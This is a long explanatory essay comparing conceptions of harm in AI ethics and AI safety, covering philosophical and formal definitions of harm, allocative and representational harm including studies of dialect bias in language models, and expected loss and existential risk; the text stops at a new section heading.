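# Rival conceptions of harm in AI ethics and AI safety

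## What "harm" means, and the two research communities that study it

Harm is the central concept in research on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI), but researchers use the word in more than one sense. For some, it covers cases where a system denies loans or jobs to members of one social group, or spreads demeaning depictions of that group. Others think first of accidents, misuse and loss of control, with outcomes as severe as human extinction. These senses come partly from two research communities with separate histories, and partly from an older disagreement among philosophers over what it means to harm someone.

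### AI ethics and AI safety

AI ethics is research on the social effects of AI, centred on fairness, accountability and power. It took shape in the 2010s. Computer scientists began holding workshops on fairness in machine learning in 2014, and the field's two main conferences, FAccT (on fairness, accountability and transparency) and AIES (on AI, ethics and society), both date from 2018. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) traces the field to work on algorithmic bias and machine ethics, together with critical theory and science and technology studies, which examines how societies and technologies shape each other. Researchers typically study questions such as whether a hiring tool scores women below equally qualified men, or who labels a model's training data and for what pay.

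AI safety is research on preventing AI systems from causing severe harm through failure, misuse or loss of human control. Bristow and colleagues trace the problems it addresses to mid-twentieth-century control theory. A small group of philosophers and programmers began working on these problems in the 2000s. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* introduced them to a wide readership in 2014, and many machine-learning researchers joined soon after. Much of the community wants above all to reduce existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential. In a typical study, researchers examine whether a model that behaves well in tests continues to do so after release, or how much it could help a novice build a weapon.

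Bristow and colleagues trace the difference partly to a disagreement about probability. Safety researchers generally expect that continued progress will make it possible to build autonomous agents that nobody can control, while ethics researchers generally think the chance of this in the foreseeable future is negligible. Their values also differ. Safety research tends to focus on protecting the greatest number of people, including future generations, while ethics research tends to focus on protecting those who already carry the heaviest burdens. But Bristow and colleagues also warn against dividing researchers into two camps. Many people hold views from both sides, and both sides worry about competitive pressure and weak accountability in the industry and support many of the same policies. The names are misleading too, because discrimination by a police system is a safety issue for the people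 it affects, and a duty to future generations is an ethical claim.

### Harm, wrong, hazard, risk and incident

Neither community has a settled definition of harm. Khan and Prithula (2026), in *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI*, found no agreed list of harms in the literature and drew up their own list of 66 types, defining harm as "any adverse effect or damage". *AI Harmonics* (2025), a framework for assessing AI risk, defines it as physical, psychological or otherwise consequential damage that individuals, groups, organisations, society or the environment experience through the use or misuse of AI. Both definitions are useful for sorting cases, but they don't explain what makes something damage, which is most of what philosophers of harm argue about.

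Four related terms are easier to define. A wrong is a breach of what one person owes another, and it can occur without harm. Someone who reads a stranger's diary and puts it back unnoticed has wronged the diarist, perhaps without harming them. Harm can also occur without a wrong, as in an earthquake. A hazard is a source of possible harm, such as a tank of chlorine or a model able to write malicious code. Risk adds how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. The European Commission's proposal for the AI Act, which *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) takes as a starting point, refers to "both the severity of the possible harm and its probability of occurrence". *AI Harmonics* defines an incident as an event in which the development, deployment or malfunction of an AI system leads to actual harm. A database of incidents therefore leaves out hazards that have not yet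 hurt anyone, so it cannot include the worst outcomes that safety researchers study, none of which has happened.

Some technical work leaves people to judge what counts as harm. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) defines harm as whatever event the designers specify. The system withholds a prediction if it estimates that releasing the prediction would raise the odds of that event by a set factor or more. This division of labour is sensible for a theorem, but the designers still need some idea of which events are harmful.

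### The philosophers' accounts

The analysis of harm best known to lawyers comes from the American philosopher Joel Feinberg, who needed one because of John Stuart Mill's harm principle, the doctrine that the state may coerce people only to prevent harm to others. In *Harm and Self-Interest*, Feinberg says that to harm a person is to invade one of their interests. People have an interest in whatever they have a stake in, so that they gain or lose depending on how it fares. Some interests, which Feinberg calls welfare interests, are in things nearly everyone needs for any plan of life, such as health and enough money. Others are in particular long-range goals, such as raising a family or writing a book. Strongly wishing for something does not by itself give a person an interest in it. A football fan who has placed no bet may long for victory but has no stake in it, so a loss disappoints the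 fan without harming them. Feinberg's later book *Harm to Others* (1984), quoted in *When is Birth Unfair to the Child?*, describes harming as "the thwarting, setting back, or defeating of an interest".

"Setting back" implies a baseline. On the counterfactual comparative account, an event harms a person if and only if they would have been better off, on balance, had it not happened. Klocksiem is a prominent advocate of this view and defends it in *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm*. The account fits most ordinary cases and covers how much an event harms someone as well as whether it does.

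The counterfactual account also has two well-known difficulties, which *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) illustrates with examples from the philosophical literature. In the first, Batman drops dead of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so the heart attack made him no worse off and, on this account, did not harm him. Philosophers call this pre-emption, where one cause produces an effect that another would otherwise have produced. In the second, Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the account counts Batman's keeping them as a harm, although it looks like a mere failure to benefit Robin.

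Causal accounts hold that an event harms someone if it causes a state of affairs that is a harm for them, whether or not it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. *Causal Accounts of Harming* (Carlson, Johansson and Risberg, 2022) observes that this view appears well equipped to handle the main problems of its rival, since the heart attack plainly caused Batman's death. But a causal account must also say what causation is and which states are harms, and Carlson and colleagues have raised hard cases for both. In one, a sick man takes a pill that partly cures him. Without it he would not have been cured at all, but two pills would have cured him completely. The pill caused his partly cured state, which is worse than full health, yet it would be odd to say that it harmed him.

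Johansson and Risberg, in *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, reject both families and define harm in terms of an event's negative influence on well-being. Ben Bradley had already concluded that harm is "a Frankensteinian jumble" that other concepts should replace. Engineers who want a machine to avoid harm still need a definition, and in 2022 two groups published formal ones.

### Two formal definitions

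Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned the counterfactual account into a statistical measure. Let *U*(*a*) be how well off a person is after action *a*, and *U*(*a*₀) how well off they would have been had the agent taken some default action *a*₀, for instance giving no treatment. Then:

harm of *a* = expected value of max(0, *U*(*a*₀) − *U*(*a*))

Taking the maximum counts only the cases in which the default would have been better, so benefits to some people do not cancel harms to others. The expectation is needed because nobody observes what would have happened under the default.

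Richens and colleagues' main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have an 80% survival rate, so an algorithm that considers only outcomes has no reason to prefer either. But treatment 2 kills some patients who would have recovered without it, while treatment 1 does not. These patients are half of the 20% killed by treatment 2, or 10% of all patients, so the harm is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2. This matches the preference for treatment 1 that Richens and colleagues attribute to doctors. They propose that a system subtract from expected utility a penalty proportional to harm. In a model of dosing for the drug aripiprazole, choosing a lower dose than the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90% and the treatment's effect by 2%.

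Beckers and colleagues start from causation instead. Let *o* be the actual outcome, *u*(*o*) its utility to the person, and *d* a default utility, roughly the level that the person could reasonably expect. An action harms the person if two conditions hold:

- *u*(*o*) is lower than *d*; and
- there was an alternative action such that taking the actual one, rather than the alternative, caused *o* rather than some better outcome.

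The test for causation changes the action while holding selected other facts as they actually were. In Batman's case, one can hold fixed that the cannonball did not kill him, since he was already dead. With that fact fixed, he would have lived without the heart attack, so the heart attack caused his death and, with life as the default, harmed him. The case of Robin's golf clubs fails the other condition, because nothing entitled Robin to expect them.

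A further condition separates harm from "strict harm". A self-driving car that cannot stop in time to avoid a stationary car steers into a fence and injures its driver, Bob. The car harmed Bob, but not strictly, because doing nothing would have been worse for him, so the manufacturer can argue that the car's action was justified. Bob replies that the car should have alerted him and that he would have steered clear. The harm is strict if that option belongs in the model and Bob is right about his driving. The definition doesn't resolve these two questions, but it shows that the dispute depends on them.

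The two groups disagree about the treatments too. In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers and colleagues calculate that treatment 1 harms 16% of patients and treatment 2 harms 20%, assuming that the treatments' effects are independent and taking a cure as the default. All the deaths from treatment 2 now count as harm, including those of patients whom the disease would have killed anyway. Most of the patients who die after treatment 1 would have survived on treatment 2, so the choice of treatment 1 caused their deaths. Beckers and colleagues make the good objection to Richens and colleagues that if no treatment is the default, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. Richens and colleagues reply that the causal definition attributes harm to some harmless actions and is intractable outside small models.

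Researchers have since built mainly on the counterfactual version, perhaps for that practical reason. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a "harm rate", the proportion of individuals who do worse under an action that is better on average. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves that an observer cannot work out from an AI system's behaviour alone how much harm its decisions would cause according to its own model of the world.

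### A refused loan

A woman applies to a bank for a loan she has the income to repay. The bank's model rejects her application because it marks down applicants from her neighbourhood, most of whom belong to one ethnic minority. Had the model not rejected it, the application would have gone to a clerk who has the same bias and would also have rejected it. Let her utility be 1 with the loan and 0 without it.

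On the counterfactual account, with the clerk's decision as the alternative, the harm is max(0, 0 − 0) = 0, so the model did not harm her. The clerk, who never saw the file, did not harm her either. She has lost a loan she qualified for, yet on this account nobody has harmed her. Worse, this happens more often when prejudice is more widespread, because the alternative decision is then more likely to be a refusal too.

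A defender of the account can change the default to an unbiased model that would have approved her, which makes the harm 1. Richens and colleagues allow this, since their default may be any suitable action or policy. But someone must then argue that fair treatment, not the clerk, is the right comparison, and the moral conclusion depends on that argument. Another defence, which goes back to Derek Parfit, is that several events can together harm a person even if each alone makes no difference. On this view, the model and the clerk's readiness to refuse would jointly harm her. *Plural harm* argues that the leading versions of this idea fail.

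The causal account treats the case like Batman's. The clerk did not refuse her, because the file never arrived. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the model's refusal, she gets the loan, so the model's refusal caused the loss. Whether the refusal harmed her depends on the default, *d*. It did if people who meet the bank's criteria may expect a loan (*d* = 1), but not if a loan is more like a gift of golf clubs (*d* = 0). The first reading seems much better for an applicant who qualifies, though Beckers and colleagues give no general method for choosing a default and accept that reasonable people will differ.

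Someone who begins with wrongs needs none of this to reach a verdict. Turning an applicant away because of her ethnicity, or because of an address that stands in for it, is discrimination whatever the clerk would have done, even if another bank lent her the money the next day on better terms and left her richer than before. Some philosophers of law think wrongs come first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law* cites Michael Moore's view that people care about harm to others because causing it breaches a moral obligation. But the verdict of discrimination is the same for a small overdraft as for a mortgage, so it doesn't measure how much people stand to lose, which a regulator with a hundred systems to inspect will want to know.

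### Four questions

Conceptions of harm differ on who can suffer it, against what baseline, through which cause, and how harms combine.

The formal definitions above cover one person with a utility. Khan and Prithula list many more possible victims, including the dead, ethnic and religious groups, public institutions, animals and ecosystems. People not yet born raise a special puzzle. Harman (2004), in *Can we harm and benefit in creating*, considers a radioactive waste policy that also slightly changes everybody's daily life, and so affects who meets whom and which children are born. Those who later suffer from the waste would not have existed under another policy. Although the policy does not seem to leave them worse off than they would otherwise have been, it is hard to say that it does them no harm.

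People who agree on who was harmed may still use different baselines to judge the harm. They may compare the person's situation with what would have happened otherwise, what the person could expect, or how the person stood beforehand. Expectations depend partly on place. Beckers and colleagues judge that a diner who leaves no tip harms the waiter in the United States but probably not in Europe. Rabenberg's *Harm* describes Seana Shiffrin's view that harm is a condition deeply at odds with the person's will, which involves no comparison between possible worlds or between times.

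Feinberg holds that only human beings can invade an interest, so an earthquake harms people in the everyday sense but not in the usual legal one. Much of what worries AI researchers also can't be traced to a single person. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, classifies each by where the harm first arose: in the system's own output or behaviour, in people's use of the system, or in wider systems such as labour markets and the environment. The refused loan falls in the first class. The coding rules limit the third class to harm that exists only in aggregate, where an investigator may find no single harmful decision.

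Adding up harms is also difficult. Beckers and colleagues imagine two policies that each do one unit of harm to 1,000 people out of 100,000. The totals are equal, but most people would judge the policies very differently if one harmed people at random and the other harmed only members of a poor minority. Counting the people harmed can even rank options in a circle. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, construct a hypothetical tuberculosis case in which at least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on no treatment, at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones, and at least two-thirds do better on no treatment than on weak antibiotics. A doctor who switches whenever a new option helps at least as many patients as it harms would go from no treatment to strong antibiotics to weak ones, and end with a treatment more harmful than none. Sawant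 and Stensrud recommend comparing expected utilities, which cannot produce a circular ranking. But this method gives the same score to the two treatments with 80% survival, even though one of them kills patients who would have recovered.

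## Harm to social groups: denied resources and demeaning portrayals

Many researchers in AI ethics think that the harm AI does is chiefly harm to identifiable social groups, such as women, Black people or speakers of a low-status dialect. They argue that individuals suffer this harm as members of a group, and that anyone who examines one person at a time will miss much of it.

The argument is that a model trained on past decisions and writing reproduces their patterns, including who got loans and whom people insulted, so its mistakes tend to fall on groups that were already worse off. Cleaner data alone would not prevent this. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, identify seven sources of harm in machine learning across data collection, development and deployment.

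Automation also makes prejudice harder to escape. A prejudiced landlord can turn applicants away only from his own flats, so they can try another landlord. If most landlords screen applicants with models that share a bias, there may be nobody else to try. The woman whose loan application was assessed by a biased model is in a similar position, because otherwise an equally biased clerk would have assessed it. On the counterfactual account, she was not harmed, but if solvent applicants from her neighbourhood get half as many loans as solvent applicants from elsewhere, comparing the two groups reveals the loss. An auditor can already make that comparison from a bank's records, whereas there are no records of the catastrophes that safety researchers fear.

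### Allocation and representation

The usual vocabulary dates from 2017, when Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach distinguished allocative from representational harm in a conference paper. Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, presented the distinction that December in a keynote at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. According to Gizmodo, she used "allocative harm" for cases where a system decides who gets or is denied a resource or opportunity, and gave the example of a bank whose AI keeps denying mortgages to women. A system does representational harm when it helps to keep a social group in a subordinate position, for instance by repeating a stereotype, even if nobody loses a resource.

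Allocative harm is much easier to detect than the harm done by demeaning portrayals. A refused mortgage is an immediate, discrete event with a date, an applicant and a sum of money, so researchers can count refusals. Demeaning portrayals affect a culture slowly and diffusely, and nobody can tell exactly when a stereotype grew stronger. In *An Epistemic Lens on Algorithmic Fairness*, Edenberg and Wood (2023) observe that most technical definitions of fairness cover only allocative harm, and that American anti-discrimination law, as courts now apply it, has much the same limit.

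The distinction draws on older work. The idea of allocative harm and its standard settings (employment, housing, education and credit) come from anti-discrimination law. The idea of representational harm comes from scholars who thought the law did not go far enough. Media researchers had argued since the 1970s that leaving a group out of films and news, which they called "symbolic annihilation", teaches audiences that the group does not matter. The sociologist Patricia Hill Collins used the term "controlling images" for stock portrayals that help keep Black women subordinate. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, whom Edenberg and Wood quote, argued that earlier legal reforms had "merely repackaged racism" because they did not address popular beliefs about Black people.

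Crawford also argued that demeaning portrayals can cause people to lose resources. In 2013 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney had found that searches for names common among Black Americans tended to bring up advertisements for criminal background checks. An employer who looks up an applicant may see such an advertisement and decide not to hire them. *A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making* (2018) reports that Crawford went further and held that biases of representation are the root cause of all allocative harm. That seems too strong. A lender with few records of recent immigrants may refuse them because its model cannot estimate their risk, even if no stereotype of immigrants affects the decision.

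### Five kinds of harm instead of two

Two categories are too few for many of the cases researchers describe. One study found that speech recognition software got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Black speakers have to repeat themselves or talk in a way that does not come naturally, which is neither a denied resource nor a demeaning portrayal. *Identifying Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2023) gives this kind of failure its own category. It reviews 172 articles and frameworks, most of them from computing research, and sorts the harms into five themes.

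| Theme | What happens | Example from Shelby and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | A system reinforces the subordination of a social group | A search for "unprofessional hairstyles" returns a disproportionate number of pictures of Black women |
| Allocative | A system withholds resources or opportunities from a marginalised group | Advertisers target housing by race, so minority families see fewer homes |
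| Quality of service | A system works worse for some groups than for others | Speech recognition mishears Black speakers nearly twice as often |
| Interpersonal | Technology damages relations between people or weakens someone's sense of control | After leaving a controlling partner, a woman learns that a second person has been connecting to her car through its app |
| Societal | Systems damage institutions, culture, the economy or the environment | Automated accounts create an illusion of mass agreement and sway votes |

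Shelby and colleagues found firm agreement in the literature on what allocative, representational and quality-of-service harm mean. They developed the interpersonal and societal themes only while sorting the remaining material. They expect the categories to overlap. For example, an applicant whose words are garbled by software in a recorded job interview may also miss out on the job. They acknowledge that their sources lean towards European and Western views, and that their focus on scholarly writing left out the work of community activists.

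### Gorillas, doctors and nurses

In 2015 a user of Google Photos, an app that sorts pictures by what they show, found that it had labelled his Black friends as gorillas. Crawford's definition counts not only the friends but Black people generally as harmed, because racists have long compared them to apes in order to deny that they are human. Most of the harm comes from that history. If the app had made the same technical error by labelling white swimmers as seals, the swimmers would probably have been amused.

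Edenberg and Wood describe a less obvious mistake made by translation software. When someone translates "she is a doctor" and "he is a nurse" into a language without gendered pronouns and then back into English, the sentences come back as "he is a doctor" and "she is a nurse". The software has to choose a pronoun because the intermediate sentence does not give the person's sex, and each choice is defensible on its own. Over millions of translations, though, women doctors disappear from the English text.

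Fixing the translations would require someone to decide what the right output is. The software could follow the actual proportions of men and women in each job, split its guesses evenly, or write "they". Crawford asked "whose idea of neutrality is at work?" in such fixes, and the question has no obvious answer here.

A mistake can do harm without being noticed, though in some cases much of the harm comes from noticing it. In the Google case, somebody saw the label, and much of the injury came from reading it. If nobody had opened the album, the case would resemble that of the stranger who reads a diary and puts it back. The label would perhaps have wronged the people in the photographs, but it would be hard to say that it harmed them. In translation, the stereotype spreads best when nobody notices the mistake, because readers assume that the original says "he is a doctor".

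Edenberg and Wood explain this second kind of case with the philosopher Miranda Fricker's idea of epistemic injustice, a wrong done to people in their capacity as knowers. Prejudice can lead listeners to believe a speaker less than they should, as when they doubt an expert because she is a woman. People may also lack the concepts to describe what is happening to them. Before the term "sexual harassment" existed, women who experienced it struggled to explain what was wrong, and others blamed their complaints on a lack of humour. On this account, demeaning representations do harm by shaping assumptions that people rarely notice, such as their idea of what an expert looks like.

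*LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, a 2026 paper on dialect bias, describes language models that turn African American English, a dialect many Black Americans speak, into standard English without telling the user. Black users find these corrections hurtful and want to choose when a model uses the dialect. Users who don't notice a correction avoid that hurt, but they send a message that isn't in their own voice.

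### Prejudice against a dialect

The best-known experiments on hidden bias in language models also concern African American English. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted a method from sociolinguistics in which listeners judge speakers from recordings in two dialects. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each paired with a translation into standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up", and its translation begins "I am so happy". They put each text into prompts such as "A person who says this tends to be" and measured the probability that the model would continue with words like "lazy" or "intelligent". The prompts never mentioned race, so any difference within a pair came from the dialect. A further test with unpaired tweets gave similar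 results.

They tested 12 models, the most advanced being GPT-4. When they asked about African Americans outright, GPT-4's top five adjectives were all favourable and included "intelligent" and "brilliant". For speakers of African American English, the top five were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". Overall, the models' hidden associations were more negative than any stereotypes of African Americans that psychologists had recorded in a series of studies going back to 1933. Larger models showed more hidden prejudice but less open prejudice. Training on human feedback made the open associations more favourable but had no clear effect on the hidden ones.

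Hofmann and colleagues then asked the models to make decisions. The models tended to match speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs, such as cook or guard. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, they convicted 68.7% of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. In murder cases, they chose death over life imprisonment 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for standard English. These results show that dialect alone can change a model's decision, which is how a hidden association could become an allocative harm. They don't predict actual sentences, because no court decides cases this way.

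Models released in 2025 still have the bias. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, yes-or-no questions about short texts in both dialects. On average, the models were 77 percentage points less likely to call a text professional when it was in African American English, and 31 points less likely to call its author hireable. Every model showed both gaps. The result on professionalism is ambiguous, because a model that only predicted how American employers would react might give the same answers. The gap in hireability is harder to excuse, because the paired texts had the same content. Törnberg made the dialect texts by applying a list of known grammatical features, but *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* cites evidence that artificial dialect understates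 the bias against real speech.

The result was different when Törnberg inserted names typical of different ethnic groups into otherwise identical biographies. All 19 models rated people with Black names as more hireable than people with white names, by an average of 3 points, but 18 of them rated people with Black names as less self-disciplined, by an average of 6 points. Törnberg suggests that developers have trained models not to discriminate by name in hiring, which outsiders can easily test, and have left less visible prejudices in place. If so, developers can remove an allocative harm without removing the demeaning association behind it. An auditor who checked only names would also approve a model that marks down Black applicants for their dialect.

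A model's bias can also depend on how people use it. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had three models from 2024 rate the same 2,019 pairs of tweets on 12 traits. The models favoured standard English when they rated one tweet at a time. The bias grew when they rated both tweets together, as they might when ranking job candidates. In DeepSeek-V3, the average effect rose by 52%.

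In these side-by-side comparisons, labelling each tweet with its dialect widened the gap in two of the models. Kondapally and colleagues say this contradicts earlier work, in which naming the group made models more favourable. But the tests differ, because Hofmann and colleagues asked about African Americans in general, while these models were still given the tweets. When Kondapally and colleagues trained one model to give both tweets in a pair the same scores, the gap narrowed on some traits and widened on others.

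Models also treat dialects from outside the United States differently. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, tested ten models on judgments about tenants, neighbours and roommates. Compared with standard American English, Nigerian Pidgin more than doubled the probability of the word "foreign" for a neighbour and raised the probability of "corrupt" for a tenant by 68%. Speakers of Nigerian Standard English, the country's prestige variety, were judged slightly more favourably than speakers of standard American English as tenants and less favourably as neighbours.

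Their average effects are small, however, and only modestly larger than those of a meaningless change, such as replacing a person who likes red with one who likes blue. Nigerian Pidgin also raised the probability of "reliable" more than that of "unreliable", so some of the effect may come from difficulty processing unfamiliar text. A language model wrote the Nigerian sentences, although two native speakers checked them.

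A study of spoken English avoids that problem. *Accent bias* (Schlosser, 2026) reports that University of Washington researchers found that models from Google and OpenAI scored American and British speakers above Chinese and Nigerian speakers in interviews and tests, even when everyone read the same script.

### Whether a demeaning portrayal is itself a harm

Abdullah and Orji measured probabilities inside models, not anything that a model wrote to a landlord. Such a model may never write about a tenant, so its associations look more like a hazard to Nigerians than a harm. Researchers disagree about what else has to happen before there is harm.

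In *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*, Chien and Danks (2024) argue that representational harm requires a change in a person's mind. They surveyed published definitions and found that nearly all refer to observable behaviour, such as derogatory language or incitement to violence. In their view, these definitions link demeaning outputs to social inequality without showing that one causes the other, as if seeing a stereotype were enough to make someone believe it. The definitions also classify as harmful some associations that may be acceptable. For example, a system that depicts people with little education as less creditworthy may be describing the economy correctly, and its description could help officials design better support.

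Chien and Danks's own definition covers changes in what people think or feel that could result in harm to an individual. Suppose a bank's system marks an applicant as a credit risk but approves the loan anyway. The applicant has the money, so there is no allocative harm. But if the mark is wrong and leads the applicant to think badly of themselves, Chien and Danks count that as a representational harm. They list questionnaires that psychologists already use for related effects, including scales for distress, social anxiety and regret over decisions. They concede that companies cannot survey users after every interaction, so researchers will often still have to infer changes in thoughts and feelings from behaviour.

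The proposal usefully makes representational harm something researchers can test for, though none of the dialect experiments measured whether anyone who used a model came to think worse of Black people. But the definition uses the word "harm" in defining harm, so it still needs an account of which changes of mind are bad for someone. It also makes the harm depend on temperament. If a Black user shrugs off the gorilla label and nobody else sees it, Chien and Danks would have to say that it did no harm. The same holds for someone who already believed the stereotype, because the label would change nothing in that person's mind. Crawford's definition avoids this problem because a group can be kept subordinate whatever its members feel. But to show that a particular label reinforced anyone's subordination, a researcher would need the causal evidence that Chien and Danks find missing.

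The photograph and translation cases suggest a less demanding condition. Someone has to see or read the portrayal, but it need not be the person portrayed, and nobody has to recognise it as demeaning. The mistranslated doctors meet this condition because readers form their idea of a doctor partly from what they read, whereas nobody has seen the label in the unopened album. This fits Feinberg's account of harm as a setback to interests, since people have an interest in how others regard them, and that interest can be set back without their knowing. How much they lose is an empirical question that researchers cannot answer with experiments on models alone.

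### Losses that fall on everyone

The view that AI harm is chiefly harm to groups accounts less well for losses that everyone shares. Shelby and colleagues define allocative harm as the withholding of resources from historically marginalised groups. If a bank's faulty model refuses loans to a thousand creditworthy applicants at random, no group does worse than any other, so the refusals are not allocative harm under this definition. The societal theme includes some widespread losses, such as financial crashes and the destabilisation of whole countries, but it does not list human extinction.

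A defender of the group-based view can reply that real disasters seldom harm people at random. Epidemics and recessions usually hit poor people hardest, and a disaster caused by AI would probably do the same. This is a good reply for any disaster that leaves survivors, since some groups would lose more than others, but not for extinction, in which every group would lose everything.

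## Harm as expected loss, up to human extinction

To compare harms that fall on everyone, researchers need a measure that doesn't depend on differences between groups. Much AI safety research relies on expected loss, which is the size of each possible loss multiplied by its probability, summed over all outcomes. Under this measure, a thousand wrongly refused loans count the same whether or not the applicants share an ethnicity. Human extinction is such an enormous loss that it ranks above other harms unless its probability is very low.

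### Probability times magnitude

If the possible outcomes have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, and losses *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, then:

expected loss = *p*₁*x*₁ + *p*₂*x*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*x*ₙ

Suppose an AI system has a one in 1,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people alive today and will otherwise kill nobody. The expected loss is 1/1,000 × 8 billion, or 8 million deaths. A safeguard that lowered the chance to 9 in 10,000 would save 800,000 lives in expectation. If another system is certain to kill 1,000 people and a regulator can fix only one of the two, the regulator should fix the first, even though it will probably kill nobody.

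Ranking harms by expected loss lets people act on a danger before it has harmed anyone. It also puts very different systems on one scale, so a regulator with a hundred systems to inspect can start with those that have the highest expected loss. And it corrects a weakness of human judgement by giving every death the same weight, when most people feel little more concern about a million deaths than about a thousand.

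The formula does not specify what counts as a loss. *x* could include the injury that a demeaning portrayal does to someone, but analysts mostly count deaths and money because these are already expressed as numbers.

### Engineering, decision theory and utilitarianism

Engineers have long thought about risk in roughly this way. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981), two American consultants who worked on nuclear safety, reduced risk analysis to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what would the consequences be? Each scenario forms a triplet with its likelihood and consequences, and the risk is the full set of triplets. An analyst can add up the probabilities from the worst scenario down to get a curve that gives the chance of reaching or exceeding each level of damage.

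But Kaplan and Garrick thought it misleading to define risk as probability times consequence. They preferred "probability and consequence", because multiplying the two equates an unlikely disaster with a likely but smaller loss. A one in 1,000 chance of killing everyone and the certainty of killing 8 million people both come to 8 million expected deaths, but in the second case 99.9% of humanity survives. Kaplan and Garrick treated risk as the whole curve of probability against consequence, and expected loss as the average of that curve. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, likewise describes risk as a probability distribution over outcomes.

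Two of Kaplan and Garrick's other ideas suit AI safety well. They treat probability as a degree of belief, so one can assign probabilities to events that have never happened. For example, someone might be as confident that a horse will win as that they will draw a number no higher than 632 from a basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. Their probability that the horse will win is then 0.632. Kaplan and Garrick also add a category for scenarios that nobody has thought of, and estimate its probability from the fact that none has occurred so far.

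Expected utility theory provides a rule for choosing between options, which a curve alone does not. It gives each outcome a number for how good or bad it is, and the best option is the one with the highest average, weighted by probability. An outcome that kills twice as many people can count as more than twice as bad. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences among gambles meet a few consistency conditions will choose as if maximising expected utility. This result matters for extinction because the simpler argument for using averages, that gains and losses even out over many decisions, fails for an event that can happen only once.

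The theory does not specify whose losses matter. Utilitarian ethics adds that everyone's welfare counts equally and can be summed across people, an assumption that many philosophers reject. The ranking by expected loss combines the engineer's list of scenarios, the theorist's average and the utilitarian's sum.

### Existential risk

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom applied this reasoning to the largest losses. He classified risks by how many people they threaten, how badly, and with what probability. Some risks are endurable, such as a stolen car for one person or a recession for a country. Others are terminal, such as death for one person or genocide for a people. An existential risk is global and terminal, because it could "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

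This definition covers more than extinction. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, includes futures in which people survive but never develop much further, for instance because a stable world regime blocks new technology, and futures in which advanced technology exists but produces little of value. Anyone who applies the definition therefore has to judge what a good future would be. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, asks whether the term should refer to a loss of potential or a loss of expected value. If a world dictatorship could fall but almost certainly won't, humanity keeps its potential but loses most of the expected value of its future.

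Bostrom's 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste* counts the loss of people who would never live. It argues that every year of delay in developing advanced technology loses a year in which a very large population could have been living happy lives. Bostrom concludes that utilitarians should still put safety ahead of speed, because a delay loses only part of the future that extinction would eliminate. If the future could last a billion years and every year were worth the same, a one percentage point increase in the risk of extinction would cause the same expected loss as a delay of 10 million years.

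The 2013 paper calculates that if the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, extinction would prevent at least 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. Lowering the risk of extinction by one millionth of a percentage point would then save 10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶ lives in expectation, or 100 million. In the example of the AI system, a one in 1,000 chance of extinction would mean an expected loss of 10 trillion lives instead of 8 million.

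Derek Parfit had reached a similar conclusion by comparing peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think that the difference between peace and the war that kills 99% is greater than the difference between the two wars. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because the surviving 1% could continue human history, which has barely begun.

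The weak point is that the people who would have lived these lives never exist, so extinction does not harm them on either the counterfactual account or Feinberg's. Bostrom assumes that the value of a life does not depend on whether it already exists. That is a claim about how much good the world contains, and someone could accept it without thinking that extinction harms people who never exist.

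People who reject the assumption still have strong reasons to prevent extinction. The 8 million expected deaths in the example are all of people alive today. Bostrom also cites the philosopher Robert Adams, who sees humanity's future as a shared project to which people owe some loyalty. Bostrom suggests, too, that each generation may have a duty to pass on what it inherited. These reasons make extinction terrible, but they don't make it a million times worse than the deaths of everyone now living, as adding up future lives does.

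### No chance to learn from the mistake

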